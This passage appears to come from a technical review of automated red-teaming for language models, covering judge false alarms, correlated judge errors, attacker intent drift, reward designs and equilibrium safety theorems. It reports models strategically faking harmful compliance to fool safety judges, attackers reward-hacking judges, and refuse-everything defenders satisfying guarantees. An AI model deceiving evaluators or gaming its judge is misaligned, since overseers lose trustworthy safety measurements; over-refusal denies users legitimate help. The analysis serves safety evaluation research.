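Some false alarms happen because the response is deceptive. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, found that some models answer harmful requests with something that sounds dangerous but is deliberately wrong. One model gave instructions for making chemicals that do not exist.

The team offered more than 80 models an explicit choice between refusing, complying and pretending to comply. Some often chose to pretend, while others, such as GPT-5 and Kimi K2, almost never did. The rate varied even within a family. It was 19% for Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and about 2% or less for three smaller Qwen3 models. The team found no training method or general tendency to lie that explained the differences.

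In a second test, the team instructed the models to pretend, removed the refusals, and gave the remaining responses to eight judges. WildGuard labelled 99.6% of DeepSeek-R1's fakes and 95.5% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's as harmful. StrongREJECT, which was designed to separate willingness to comply from the quality of the answer, gave the same two sets average scores of 0.96 and 0.98 out of 1. The original Llama Guard did best but still flagged about three quarters of the fakes, and Panfilov and colleagues attribute its better result to its general tendency to miss harm. More capable models usually wrote more convincing fakes.

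Confirming that a faked answer is harmless is hard because it takes an expert in the subject. The team's main evidence came from probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations instead of its output. The team tested the probes on arithmetic problems reworded to involve crime, where a deliberately wrong answer is easy to detect. The probes worked well on most of the larger models and poorly on small ones. On three models with 32 billion parameters, they flagged over 99% of the faked answers and less than 5% of answers to ordinary requests. This is good evidence that the models were being dishonest, but a dishonest answer can still contain some true and dangerous details.

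Fake responses can also misdirect an attack while it is being optimised. The team ran GCG against a version of Qwen3-32B that had been instructed to pretend, and the attack quickly produced responses that the HarmBench classifier scored as harmful. The probe classified 96% of them as fake. In self-play, an attacker rewarded for such fakes would learn to write prompts that elicit more of them.

Whether flagging fake harmful instructions is a false alarm depends on what the judge is supposed to detect. The annotators in *A Coin Flip for Safety* rated compliance and ignored whether the instructions would work, so they counted convincing fakes as harmful. If the aim is to measure real danger, the study undercounts false alarms.

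### When real successes are rare

Even a fairly good judge reports mostly false successes when few attacks work. Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 attempts on a defender whose true ASR is 2%. The judge catches every harmful response but wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. It then reports 20 real successes and 49 false ones (5% of the 980 failed attempts). The reported ASR is 6.9%, and 71% of the reported successes are false.

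The table repeats the calculation for other defenders, with the same judge.

| True ASR | Real successes | False successes | Reported ASR | Share of successes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 25 | 52.5% | 5% |
| 10% | 100 | 45 | 14.5% | 31% |
| 2% | 20 | 49 | 6.9% | 71% |
| 0.5% | 5 | about 50 | 5.5% | 91% |

For a true ASR of a, a false-alarm rate of f and a miss rate of m, the share of successes that are false is

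f(1 − a) / [f(1 − a) + (1 − m)a].

Eiras and colleagues measured f = 12% and m = 2% for WildGuard on ordinary responses. At these rates, if the true ASR is 2%, about 86% of the responses WildGuard flags as harmful are false positives.

As a defender gets safer during training, it moves down the table, and a growing share of the attacker's wins comes from false alarms. Progress also becomes harder to detect. Between the last two rows, real successes fall by three quarters, but the reported ASR drops only from 6.9% to 5.5%.

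Repeated attempts make this worse, because many evaluations count a request as broken if any attempt at it succeeds. If false alarms were independent, a judge with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag at least one of 10 harmless responses to a request about 40% of the time, and at least one of 100 over 99% of the time. The true figures are probably lower, because a model's responses to the same request resemble each other and the judge's errors tend to occur together. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

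### Whether judges make the same mistakes

A second judge helps only if it gets different responses wrong. In the same study, one judge was right on 54% of responses overall, but on only 17% of those that all the other judges had labelled incorrectly. For several of the requests, the judges were nearly unanimous and usually wrong. Averaging the judges' scores did not bring them much closer to the human ratings.

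Guard models do not share all of their mistakes. On Eiras and colleagues' original responses, ShieldGemma missed 25 of the 50 harmful ones and WildGuard missed one, so WildGuard caught at least 24 that ShieldGemma missed. To reduce errors, researchers often take a majority vote of several judges. For example, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) count a response as unsafe in *RAG-Safety-Bench* if at least two of Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard flag it. But the vote is still wrong when two of the judges make the same mistake, and measuring how often that happens requires trusted labels.

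Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for general language models that choose the better of two responses. For each judge, they recorded which items it got wrong and then computed the correlation between judges' errors. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The team made ten judges from five open models by giving each model two different scoring prompts. Their ρ was 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges.

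The strongest models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, but on 300 pairs from a safety dataset they had an error correlation of 0.60, which made them equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Individually, they were right 71% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 68% of the time. A panel of eleven, which added three Gemini models and five weaker open models, was equivalent to about three independent judges, but its majority vote was still right only 71% of the time.

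*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar overlap in errors on a task outside safety. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors were independent, we would expect less than one such item in the whole test.

These two studies used general models, and the overlap between guard models could be larger or smaller. The results from *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggest that it is large on responses from attacks. An attacker that learns to trigger false alarms from its training judge may therefore also trigger them from a held-out judge.

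### Average accuracy and trained players

Average accuracy obscures much of this problem when few attacks succeed. In the example with a true ASR of 2%, the judge labels 95.1% of responses correctly, yet most of the successes it reports are false. A judge that labelled every response harmless would be right 98% of the time and would never detect a successful attack.

A judge can also make more mistakes during training than its test accuracy suggests, because a trained player may favor responses that are rare in the test set. Test accuracy weights each type of response by its share of the set. Suppose one unusual style makes up 1% of a test set, and the judge misses all harm in that style. These mistakes lower its accuracy by at most one percentage point, and a random sample of 100 responses from the set may not include the style at all. If the defender learns to write half of its harmful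 responses in that style, the judge will miss at least half of those harmful responses.

The judge's measured accuracy was correct for the test responses, but the defender no longer produces responses like those. The attacker can also shift toward prompts that cause false alarms. A type of prompt that triggers them 60% of the time may be too rare to affect the judge's average, but it will earn the attacker far more reward than one that triggers them 5% of the time.

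A judge's error rate measured before the players are trained may not hold afterward. To measure it again, people have to label new samples of the trained players' output, including responses the judge passed as safe. Flagged responses can reveal false alarms, but they include none of the unsafe responses the judge missed, which a defender would learn to exploit.

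## Attackers that score without a real attack

An attack is worth finding if it keeps the seed's request, gets the defender to fulfill it, and stays within the designers' rules. The judge's label for the response covers only part of these requirements, so an attacker can earn reward for exchanges that no human red-teamer would report as a success.

An attacker can score without a real attack through intent drift, where its rewrite of a seed request no longer asks for what the seed did. If the rewritten request is harmless, it isn't a real attack. If it is harmful in a different way and the defender complies, the defender has really failed, but the designers haven't learned how it handles the seed's request. This drift can also reduce coverage, because the attacker can turn seeds on a thousand subjects into attacks on just one.

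An attacker can also score by getting the judge to flag a harmless exchange. These false alarms often occur together with drift, but finding them requires checking the response, not just comparing the prompt with the seed, which is how drift is found.

An attacker can also break the rules of the threat model, which specifies what the attacker may know and do. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker that could read only the seed and had no access to the defender's parameters or internal states. The attacker was also instructed to leave step-by-step instructions, answers and operational details out of its prompts. Without such a rule, an attacker could write the dangerous material itself and ask the defender to tidy it up. The judge might correctly label the response harmful, but the defender would have added almost nothing. A prompt with text aimed at the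 judge is also invalid, because it tests the scoring system instead of the defender. GPT-Red's training includes validity checks on attacks.

### A rising reward and a lost request

The clearest published example comes from EvoSafety, the training system in *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution*. Its attacker is Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. For each harmful request, the attacker receives two known attack techniques from a library, each with a prompt it produced and a note on whether that prompt worked. The attacker then writes its own prompt. A small defence model adds a short safety instruction, and a frozen target model responds to both.

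The judge is the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard. In the first round, the attacker trains for 200 steps, with 32 requests per step and 16 prompts per request. The judge therefore scores 102,400 responses before the defence model's first round of reinforcement learning begins.

EvoSafety examines an attacker whose only reward is the judge's score. Figure 5 shows that the reward kept rising during training, while the attacker's prompts gradually stopped preserving the intent of the requests. In the example beside the plot, the request was meant to obtain a social security number, but the attacker's prompt contained only rules for formatting the response.

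The team attributes this to overfitting to the judge, which they say gave high rewards even when the prompts did not reliably draw harmful responses. Those wins would then be false alarms. The paper's main text describes the problem a little differently, as responses that earn high rewards but depart from the request's intent. That description would also fit harmful responses on the wrong subject, which the judge would be right to flag.

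The formatting example is more likely a false alarm, since it is hard to see what harm such a prompt could draw out. But the team reports no human labels for the responses in this run, so the share of false alarms is unknown. The text with the figure also doesn't explain how they measured consistency of intent. The experiment is good evidence that reward and consistency of intent can diverge, but weaker evidence about which mistakes the judge made.

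The reward formula in EvoSafety suggests one possible mechanism. The judge's input includes the response and the original request, which comes from the dataset, but not the attacker's prompt. If the request asks for somebody's social security number and the response is neatly formatted and doesn't refuse, the judge may mistake it for compliance. The attacker would then only need a prompt that the defender doesn't refuse, even a harmless one. The paper doesn't test this explanation, but one could do so by scoring the same responses again, paired with the prompts that produced them. If the scores fell sharply, the mismatch between request and response was probably the loophole.

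The attacker can't disguise the original request, which is a good reason to show it to the judge. Self-RedTeam's judge instead labels the attacker's rewrite. This judge can miss a harmful prompt that is well disguised, but it can detect when a prompt no longer asks for anything harmful.

### Unfaithful rewriting with an accurate judge

Liu and colleagues saw a related problem when they trained Self-RedTeam's attacker against a fixed defender. Revision faithfulness, the share of rewrites that kept the seed's class, fell to about 60%, while the attack success rate stayed high. They conclude that the attacker was relying on unfaithful rewrites instead of covering more kinds of attack.

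A faithfulness of 60% is only 10 points above what an attacker would score by turning every seed into a harmful request, because half of the seeds were harmful and half were benign. If all the harmful seeds stayed harmful, a score of 60% would mean that 80% of the benign seeds had become harmful. The score would also be 60% if all the benign seeds stayed benign and 80% of the harmful ones became harmless.

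The payoffs suggest the attacker mostly abandoned the benign seeds. Suppose every reward size is 1, and the defender complies with a harmful prompt with probability s and refuses otherwise. If the attacker keeps a benign seed benign and the defender answers helpfully, the attacker earns −1, which is −2 from the game and +1 for faithfulness. If it turns the seed into a harmful request, it earns an average of 4s − 2 from the game and −1 for unfaithfulness, or 4s − 3 in total, which is better whenever s is above ½. At s = 0.9, the harmful rewrite earns an average of 0.6, compared with −1 for keeping the seed benign. The attacker has no similar reason to abandon a harmful seed, because a real attack on that seed earns an average of 4s − 1, or 2.6 at the same s.

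All the labels in this calculation are correct, so the fall in faithfulness is not in itself evidence that the attacker was exploiting the judge. The attacker could reach 60% by eliciting truly harmful responses to requests it was never given. GPT-4o classified 86.3% of the attacks under a single tactic, and that narrowness fits this reading.

The faithfulness measure would also miss drift that does exploit the judge, because it relies on the same prompt label as the revision term. To measure how often this happened, people would have to label a sample of the rewrites and responses and report the results separately for harmful and benign seeds.

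A larger faithfulness reward would keep the attacker from abandoning benign seeds. If the other reward sizes stay at 1 and the faithfulness reward is ρ, staying benign earns more whenever ρ exceeds 2s, so any value above 2 is enough. But this would increase the penalty for a real attack that the judge misclassifies as benign.

Self-RedTeam has another protection that does not depend on the reward. Half of its training prompts go to the defender without being rewritten. Even if the attacker's rewrites lose the original prompts' intent, the defender still trains on plain harmful and benign requests, though these don't teach it to recognise disguised ones.

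### Paying only for prompts that resemble the request

EvoSafety's repair is a similarity gate. Let x₀ be the original request, x the attacker's prompt and y the response. The attacker's reward is

R = 1[sim(x, x₀) > τ] × J(x₀, y),

where J is the judge's score and the bracket equals 1 if the similarity is above a threshold τ and 0 otherwise. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity measures how closely two vectors align. A prompt with only formatting rules should be far from a request for a social security number, so it should earn nothing regardless of the judge's score.

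Earlier systems compared the request with the response, so they had to generate a response first. Checking the prompt instead is meant to reject drifted prompts before the target model answers them. However, the algorithm printed in the paper queries the target for every prompt and applies this check only afterwards, so it still generates responses to the prompts it rejects.

The gate relies on the prompt's similarity to the request being a good guide to the response's similarity. The paper's main text promises a proof, but its appendix proves something more limited. Let E(·) be a text's vector. The appendix assumes that, among prompts that still preserve the intent, the average response vector is close to a linear function of the prompt vector, WE(x) + b, with an error of at most δ. The expected similarity between the request and the response is then within δ of

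⟨WᵀE(x₀), E(x)⟩ + c,

while the gate measures ⟨E(x₀), E(x)⟩. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which measures alignment, and c doesn't depend on the prompt. Both expressions are linear in the prompt vector, but they can rank prompts differently unless WᵀE(x₀) points in about the same direction as E(x₀). The appendix acknowledges this and calls prompt similarity a candidate proxy, to be checked by experiment. Another difficulty is that the assumption covers only prompts that preserve the intent, while the gate is needed for the ones that don't.

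With the gate, the trained attacker's average ASR over five target models was 92.8% when judged by Qwen3Guard and 86.3% when judged by GPT-4.1, which gave no reward in training. The gap would probably be much bigger if the attacker had mainly learned to exploit Qwen3Guard. It was bigger for two attacks that did not learn from Qwen3Guard's rewards. PAP fell from 58.1% to 37.9%, and ActorAttack from 75.4% to 40.9%.

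The small gap is partly a ceiling effect, since both judges gave the attacker 100% on the largest Llama model. On GPT-5.1, the gap was 21 points. The comparison also doesn't include an attacker trained without the gate. The paper's ablations (tests that remove one component at a time) vary the attack techniques and the defence model's memory, but not the gate. So it isn't clear how much of the result is due to the gate.

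### Multiplying success by intent

Markasserithodi and colleagues made preserving the seed's intent part of the score. They trained their attacker, a 14-billion-parameter version of the open model Hermes 4, without examples of known attacks. It produced eight rewrites for each of 1,000 seeds, and Llama 3.1 8B answered them. The team had first removed seeds that only stated an opinion, which contained no request to preserve and made up a large part of the source dataset.

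The attacker's reward is

R = S × I.

S is a bypass score from the StrongREJECT judge. It is 0 if the defender refuses. Otherwise, it is the average of two ratings from 0 to 1, one for how specific the harmful information is and one for how convincing the response is. I is an intent score from 0 to 1, which another language model assigns by comparing the response with the original seed.

Markasserithodi and colleagues argue that adding the two scores would encourage drift, because a high bypass score could make up for a low intent score. The table compares the sum and the product for three invented rewrites.

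| Rewrite | S | I | S + I | S × I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifted, with a full answer to a different request | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.09 |
| Faithful and partly successful | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.45 |
| Faithful but refused | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |

The last row applies when the intent score is based on the prompt. CHASE scores the response instead. Its human annotators' scale gives a plain refusal 0 for intent, so a refused rewrite should earn 0 in CHASE under either formula.

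Both formulas rank the partial success highest, but the drifted rewrite scores 71% as high as the partial success under the sum and only 20% as high under the product. If the intent score measures the prompt, an attacker rewarded by the sum can also score 1.0 by copying the seed without attempting an attack.

With other numbers, adding the scores ranks the drifted rewrite above a real attack. A modest attack with scores of 0.3 and 0.6 has a sum of 0.9, slightly below the drifted rewrite's, but its product is 0.18, twice the drifted rewrite's. When two pairs of scores have the same sum, the pair whose scores are closer together has the larger product.

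The product also gives more reward for raising the lower score. Starting from the drifted rewrite, a small increase in intent adds nine times as much reward as an equal increase in bypass, because the gain from raising either score is proportional to the other score. Under the sum, both increases add the same reward.

The product has its own weakness, because it gives a drifted rewrite a higher reward (0.09) than a faithful one that the defender refuses (0). When the defender is strong enough to refuse every faithful rewrite, a drifted one is the attacker's best option.

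GRPO, the training algorithm in both CHASE and EvoSafety, can magnify this small difference. In its usual form, it normalises rewards as Self-RedTeam does, but only across the outputs for one seed. If seven of the eight rewrites earn 0 and the drifted one earns 0.09, the drifted rewrite gets a normalised reward of +2.65 and the others get −0.38. These values would be the same if the drifted rewrite had earned 0.9, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards.

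The drifted rewrite gains much less when the group also contains a real success. With six refusals, one drifted rewrite and the partial success from the table, the drifted rewrite drops to +0.15 and the partial success gets +2.59. The product therefore discourages drift while some faithful attacks still work, but much less once the defender refuses them all. A similarity gate then does better if it recognises the drift, because the drifted rewrite earns exactly 0, like the refusals.

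The paper claims that the product eliminates intent drift, but it doesn't test an additive reward for comparison. Its ablation changes the attacks that the defender trains on, but not the attacker's reward. The attacker's results are also hard to interpret. Over three rounds, the share of its attacks that avoided a refusal rose from 51% to 76%, while their average bypass score fell from 0.47 to 0.22, and the paper doesn't report how well they preserved the seeds' intent.

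### How reliable the intent score is

The intent judge is another learned proxy, so an attacker can exploit its mistakes too. Markasserithodi and colleagues compared its scores with human ratings on 100 prompt-response pairs. Three of the co-authors rated each response from 0 (an outright refusal) to 5 (fulfils every part of the request). The judge's scores correlated at 0.841 with the average human rating, and the average error was 0.169.

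A correlation of 0.841 means that a straight-line fit to the judge's scores would account for about 71% of the variation in the human averages. This is a good result, but a sample with many outright refusals and full answers would raise the correlation, because the two are easy to tell apart. The humans also disagreed with each other. Cohen's kappa for each pair was 0.47, 0.48 and 0.70, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

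If the average error of 0.169 is on the reward's scale from 0 to 1, errors of that size would not reverse the ranking in the invented example. Suppose the judge rates the drifted rewrite's intent 0.169 too high and the partial success's 0.169 too low. The drifted rewrite then earns 0.24 and the partial success 0.37. The drifted rewrite would earn more than 0.45 only if the judge rated its intent above 0.5 instead of 0.1. We can't tell from the average error how often the judge makes a mistake that large. Reinforcement learning would favour any kind of prompt that caused one.

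The sample was also easier than the data in training. It contained base-model outputs, human-written responses and synthetic examples of successful attacks. The paper doesn't report a similar check on responses to the trained attacker, whose prompts had been optimised against the judge.

Another problem is that the scale gives partial credit for staying on the subject. A response in the right context that avoids answering the question gets 2 out of 5. In one published example, the prompt asked a question based on an ethnic stereotype about alcoholism, and the model replied with a neutral definition of alcoholism. Human raters gave this reply an average of 1.67, or 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. A drifted prompt that stays on the seed's subject could therefore get a moderate intent score for a harmless response. The bypass score should then be low, because it is meant to measure how specific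 the harmful information is. But if the StrongREJECT judge mistakes harmless detail for harmful detail, the product of the two scores can still be substantial.

Multiplying the scores helps most when the two judges make different mistakes, but faked answers could mislead both. StrongREJECT scored two sets of the fakes that Panfilov and colleagues studied close to its maximum. The intent judge would probably give a good fake a high score too, because it looks like a full answer to the seed. The attacker could then earn nearly the maximum reward for instructions that don't work.

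### What the repairs miss

The table shows how the three designs would handle different ways an attacker can score without a real attack. The entries follow from the reward formulas, and none of the three teams tested all of these cases.

| Empty success | Self-RedTeam's faithfulness term | EvoSafety's similarity gate | CHASE's product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless rewrite of a harmful seed, correctly labelled | Penalises it | Blocks it if the wording is far from the seed | Gives it little reward |
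| A harmful request on a different subject | Treats it as faithful | Blocks it if the subject is far enough from the seed | Gives it little reward |
| A harmless rewrite that the judge flags as harmful | Rewards it as faithful | Blocks it if the wording is far from the seed | Gives it little reward if the intent judge is right |
| A prompt that quotes the seed but asks for something harmless | Depends on the judge's label | Probably lets it through | Gives it little reward if the intent judge is right |
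| A prompt that supplies the harmful material itself | Treats it as faithful | Lets it through if it stays close to the seed | Can give it full reward |

Only a check on the prompt's contents can catch the case in the last row. CHASE's instructions to the attacker forbid such prompts, but its intent judge compares the response with the seed without checking the rewrite. The intent score can therefore still be high when the defender repeats harmful material that the attacker wrote.

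### Indirect attacks

A similarity gate can also make the opposite mistake and reject a real attack because its wording is too far from the seed. Many effective attacks are indirect. For example, EvoSafety's library includes techniques that restate the request in formal logic or a structured query language, although the team held these back for testing. If the embedding model places such a prompt far from the plain request, the attacker gets no reward, even if the target gives a fully harmful response. The attacker would then learn to avoid some of the disguises that a red team most needs to find.

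The paper doesn't report how many real attacks the gate rejected. To measure this, one could train without the gate, have people confirm which attacks succeeded, and count how many of those fall below the threshold.

Some indirect evidence suggests that EvoSafety's attacker learned to write direct prompts. The team gave several guard models only the prompts that had succeeded against a target. Qwen3Guard flagged at least 99.5% of the trained attacker's prompts as harmful, and WildGuard flagged at least 97.9%. For Jailbreak-R1, an earlier attacker also trained with reinforcement learning, Qwen3Guard flagged 61–87% of the successful prompts and WildGuard 62–86%, depending on the target model. The trained attacker's prompts worked very well on the targets, but an ordinary input filter would have stopped nearly all of the successful ones.

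We would expect this if the gate rewarded prompts for staying close to the request, since quoting the request is the easiest way to do that. The paper's example of the attacker's inventiveness is a prompt that repeats the whole request word for word, twice. However, the attacker may have learned to quote requests before the gate had any effect. The prompts from both retrieved techniques in that example also quote the request in full, and so does the published sample of the attacker's initial training data. A comparison with Jailbreak-R1 can't separate these causes, because the two attackers differ in much more than the gate.

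The target's response to that example shows another limit of checking only the prompt. The request was for a detailed tutorial on smuggling cash, and the response was a story whose plan contains little more than "misdirection, deception, and bribery". The prompt passes the gate because it preserves the intent, but the response would be of little use to a smuggler. A score for how specific the harmful information is, like the one in CHASE, should be low for this response.

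Comparing the response with the seed, as CHASE does, is also fairer to indirect attacks, because a prompt in formal logic can get a high intent score if the response provides what the seed asked for. But it takes more computation, because the defender has to respond to every rewrite and a second model has to assess the result. A designer could combine the two methods by using a low similarity threshold to reject only prompts that have clearly lost the request, then scoring intent on the responses to the rest. The threshold would have to be low enough to admit disguised requests, so it may also admit some prompts that have drifted.

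## The equilibrium guarantee and the defender that refuses everything

Liu and colleagues support Self-RedTeam with a theorem, proved for a simplified version of the game. If the attacker and defender reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing only its own strategy, the defender responds safely to every possible prompt. But a defender that refuses every request also meets this guarantee, and "safely" here only means that the judge scores the response as safe.

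### Theorem 1

In the simplified game, the judge's score r_φ(x, y) for a response y to a prompt x is −1 if the response is unsafe and 0 or more if it is safe. Refusing is safe but unhelpful, so it scores 0 on every prompt. The players compete over the average score.

Let D*(x) be the defender's response to prompt x at a Nash equilibrium. Theorem 1 states that

r_φ(x, D*(x)) ≥ 0 for every prompt x.

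The proof assumes the opposite and reaches a contradiction.

1. Suppose the players are at an equilibrium, but the defender gives an unsafe response to some prompt.
2. The attacker could send that prompt every time, which would make the average score −1. At an equilibrium the attacker can't gain by switching, so the average must already be −1.
3. The defender could switch to refusing everything, which would make the average score 0.
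4. The defender would therefore gain by changing alone, so the players were not at an equilibrium after all.

The prompt in step 1 doesn't have to be one the attacker is using. If the defender handled any prompt badly, the attacker would have a reason to switch to it, so the theorem also covers prompts that never come up in play. A benchmark, by contrast, only tests the prompts it contains.

### Whether training reaches an equilibrium

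Liu and colleagues note in Appendix B.1 that the theorem describes an equilibrium but does not show that training converges to one. When their runs ended after 200 steps, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 still gave harmful responses to 37.2% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts, down from 74.2% originally. At the theorem's equilibrium, the training judge would rate none of its responses harmful.

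The appendix cites as encouraging evidence that the judge labelled nearly 100% of the defender's responses harmless during training. However, this rate only covers prompts from the current attacker and the dataset. An equilibrium requires that no other attacker could do better. The obvious test is to freeze the defender and train a new attacker against it.

In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) trained the attacker and defender as separate models, in alternation. They matched attackers and defenders from different stages of training on 320 HarmBench requests and concluded that the game gradually stabilised and reached an equilibrium. But all of those attackers came from the same run. AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack from outside the run, succeeded on 54.7% of requests against their 7-billion-parameter defender, compared with 75% before training. GPT-4o judged this test and Qwen3Guard gave the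 training rewards, so some of the successes may reflect a difference between judges. Even so, a rate this high casts doubt on the claim of equilibrium, in which no attacker could gain by changing strategy.

### What a refusal earns in Self-RedTeam

Step 3 of the proof requires that refusing never scores below 0. Under Self-RedTeam's actual reward, a refusal that the judge labels correctly earns r_harm + r_refusal if the judge labels the prompt harmful, and r_harm − r_refusal if it labels the prompt benign. The second amount is negative if r_refusal is larger than r_harm.

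The theorem assumes that a score of 0 or more means the judge labelled the response harmless. The relative sizes also determine whether this assumption holds. The table gives the extremes, which follow from the reward formula.

| r_harm | r_refusal | Lowest payoff for a response labelled harmless | Highest payoff for a response labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
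| 1 | 2 | −1 | +1 |

The theorem's assumptions match the actual reward only if r_harm is larger than r_refusal. If the two are equal, a response that the judge labelled harmful can receive a payoff of 0. Liu and colleagues' formulas don't show which case applies.

The format and revision-faithfulness terms are not zero-sum, so Appendix B.1 treats them as limits on which strategies the players may use. The attacker must still be able to write benign prompts, and the defender must follow the response format and must not refuse benign queries. Liu and colleagues say the theorem applies "verbatim" to this restricted game.

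The proof doesn't quite work under the new rules, because they forbid the defender in step 3, which refuses everything. A defender that refuses harmful prompts and answers benign ones safely can replace it, since it also scores at least 0. The rules may also stop the attacker from sending one harmful prompt every time, but sending it slightly more often would be enough to lower the average. The repaired proof needs the extra assumption that the defender can tell harmful prompts from benign ones, whereas the original defender didn't have to read them.

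In training, finite penalties replace these strict rules. According to an argument in the appendix, large enough penalties bring the result close to an equilibrium of the restricted game. But the penalties cover only the format and the attacker's faithfulness, so only the refusal part of the game payoff enforces the rule against refusing benign queries.

### A guarantee about the judge's verdict

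Even at an exact equilibrium, the theorem would apply only to the judge's score r_φ, not to real safety r*. The attacker gets no reward for harm that the judge misses, so training does not push it to find such harm, however long training continues. A defender could satisfy the theorem on every prompt if it padded its harmful answers with the kind of harmless text that misled WildGuard in Eiras and colleagues' test.

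The simplified game can even favour a harmful answer over a refusal. Liu and colleagues assume a judge that rates helpfulness as well as harmfulness, so a mere refusal scores 0. If the judge misses the harm in a detailed answer to a dangerous request, it may rate that answer both safe and helpful and score it above 0. An equilibrium defender must give a response with the highest available score on any prompt the attacker sends, so it would have to give this answer. Self-RedTeam's actual reward is better in this respect, because refusing a prompt that the judge correctly labels harmful earns the maximum.

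The judge can also make step 3 fail. If a refusal repeats the wording of the request and the judge labels the refusal harmful, refusing scores −1 on that prompt, and the defender no longer has a response that the judge is certain to label safe.

### From a useless defender to an ideal one

*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa et al., 2026) raises a different objection, which holds even if the judge is perfect. It shows that the equilibria of the simplified game range from a defender that always refuses to an ideal defender, which gives the best possible safe response to every prompt.

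Suppose that no safe response to a malicious prompt can score above 0, but a helpful answer to any other prompt can. The ideal defender then scores 0 on malicious prompts and more than 0 on the rest. The attacker minimizes the defender's average score by sending only malicious prompts, which makes the average 0.

Always refusing also scores 0 whatever the attacker sends, so the attacker can't gain by changing its strategy. If no defender could average above 0 against that attacker, the defender can't gain by changing either, and the two strategies form an equilibrium. An attacker that sends only malicious prompts meets this condition. La Malfa and colleagues focus on attackers that stay close to such a strategy and prove that a small change in the attacker's strategy changes the defender's payoff only slightly.

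The condition fails once the attacker must also send harmless prompts. If half of its prompts are harmless and a helpful answer to each scores 0.5, a defender that answers those and refuses the others averages 0.25. Always refusing still averages 0, so it is no longer the best choice.

Without harmless prompts, a defender that refuses everything gets the same training reward as the ideal defender, because both average 0 on malicious prompts. This is a strong objection to relying on the theorem, but a weaker one to Self-RedTeam as built, where half of the seeds are benign.

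*Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to whole conversations. Its co-authors include Mickel Liu and Natasha Jaques, who helped develop Self-RedTeam. The game covers mosaic attacks, in which an attacker splits a harmful request into fragments that each look innocent. The defender's payoff is −1 if the conversation as a whole is harmful and 0 otherwise, regardless of how helpful the defender is. The paper assumes that a conversation made up only of refusals is never harmful.

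Under that assumption, Proposition 6.1 states that always refusing is optimal for the defender in the worst case and forms a Nash equilibrium with every attacker that responds to it optimally. No defender can score above 0 in this game, and one that always refuses scores 0 against every attacker. All attackers do equally badly against it, so each of them is responding optimally. The earlier result needed a condition on the attacker because a helpful answer could score above 0, but that condition is unnecessary here because no answer can.

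*Reflections and Fragments* instead proposes choosing, among defenders that never fail on malicious conversations, the one that is most helpful in its worst benign conversation. This can still require refusing harmless requests. The paper proves that if the same fragment is useful in a benign conversation and completes a harmful one, a defender that sees only the current prompt must refuse it in both to avoid all failures on malicious conversations.

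To do better, the defender needs a memory of the earlier turns, which the paper calls a watchman. If the watchman wrongly treats an unsafe point in the conversation as safe with probability at most δ, the chance of failure over N turns is at most Nδ. With a 1% error rate, the defender can fail in up to 3% of three-turn malicious conversations. If the watchman wrongly treats 10% of the useful points as risky, the defender keeps at least 90% of the helpfulness it would have with a perfect memory, provided that helpfulness adds up across turns.

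### A best response to every prompt

Wen and colleagues prove a stronger theorem for MAGIC by using a stricter kind of equilibrium, the subgame-perfect equilibrium. It requires the defender to give its best response to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. An ordinary Nash equilibrium requires this only for prompts the attacker does send. For the others, the defender only has to respond well enough that the attacker has no reason to switch to them.

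Their theorem states that if every prompt has some refusal or safe fallback that scores at least 0, then every response the defender might give at a subgame-perfect equilibrium also scores at least 0. For any prompt, let M be the highest score available, which is at least 0 because of the fallback. If the defender sometimes gave a response that scored below M, it could raise its average by giving the best response instead. At equilibrium, all of its responses must therefore score exactly M.

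The difference matters because language models usually sample their responses, so the same prompt can get a safe response one time and a harmful one the next. For such a defender, the proof of Theorem 1 only shows that the average score on each prompt is at least 0. Suppose the average in play is 0 and the attacker is not using a certain prompt. If the defender answers that prompt harmfully 20% of the time and otherwise gives a safe answer that scores 0.5, the prompt's average score is 0.2, so the attacker would gain nothing by switching to it. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules this out. The gap exists only on prompts where a safe answer can score above 0, because if the best safe score is 0, any chance of a harmful response brings the average below 0.

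The stricter definition also rules out a defender that always refuses, although Wen and colleagues present their theorem as a result about safety. If a helpful answer to some harmless prompt scores higher than a refusal, refusing is not the best response to that prompt, even if the attacker never sends it.

Training can't enforce this directly, because a prompt that never occurs provides no learning signal. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that large language models generally can't reach an exact subgame-perfect equilibrium, and they approximate one with alternating updates. Their theorem depends on the judge's score in the same way as Theorem 1.

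### Making unnecessary refusals costly

The formulas for Self-RedTeam's actual payoffs imply that a defender that refuses everything cannot be part of an equilibrium, even without a stricter definition of equilibrium. A defender that can predict the judge's label for each prompt can earn the maximum payoff against any attacker by refusing the prompts labelled harmful and giving harmless answers to the rest. At an equilibrium, such a defender must earn the maximum on every prompt, because the attacker would otherwise switch to one where the defender earned less. A defender that refuses everything earns less than the maximum on prompts that the judge labels benign, so the attacker would gain by sending those.

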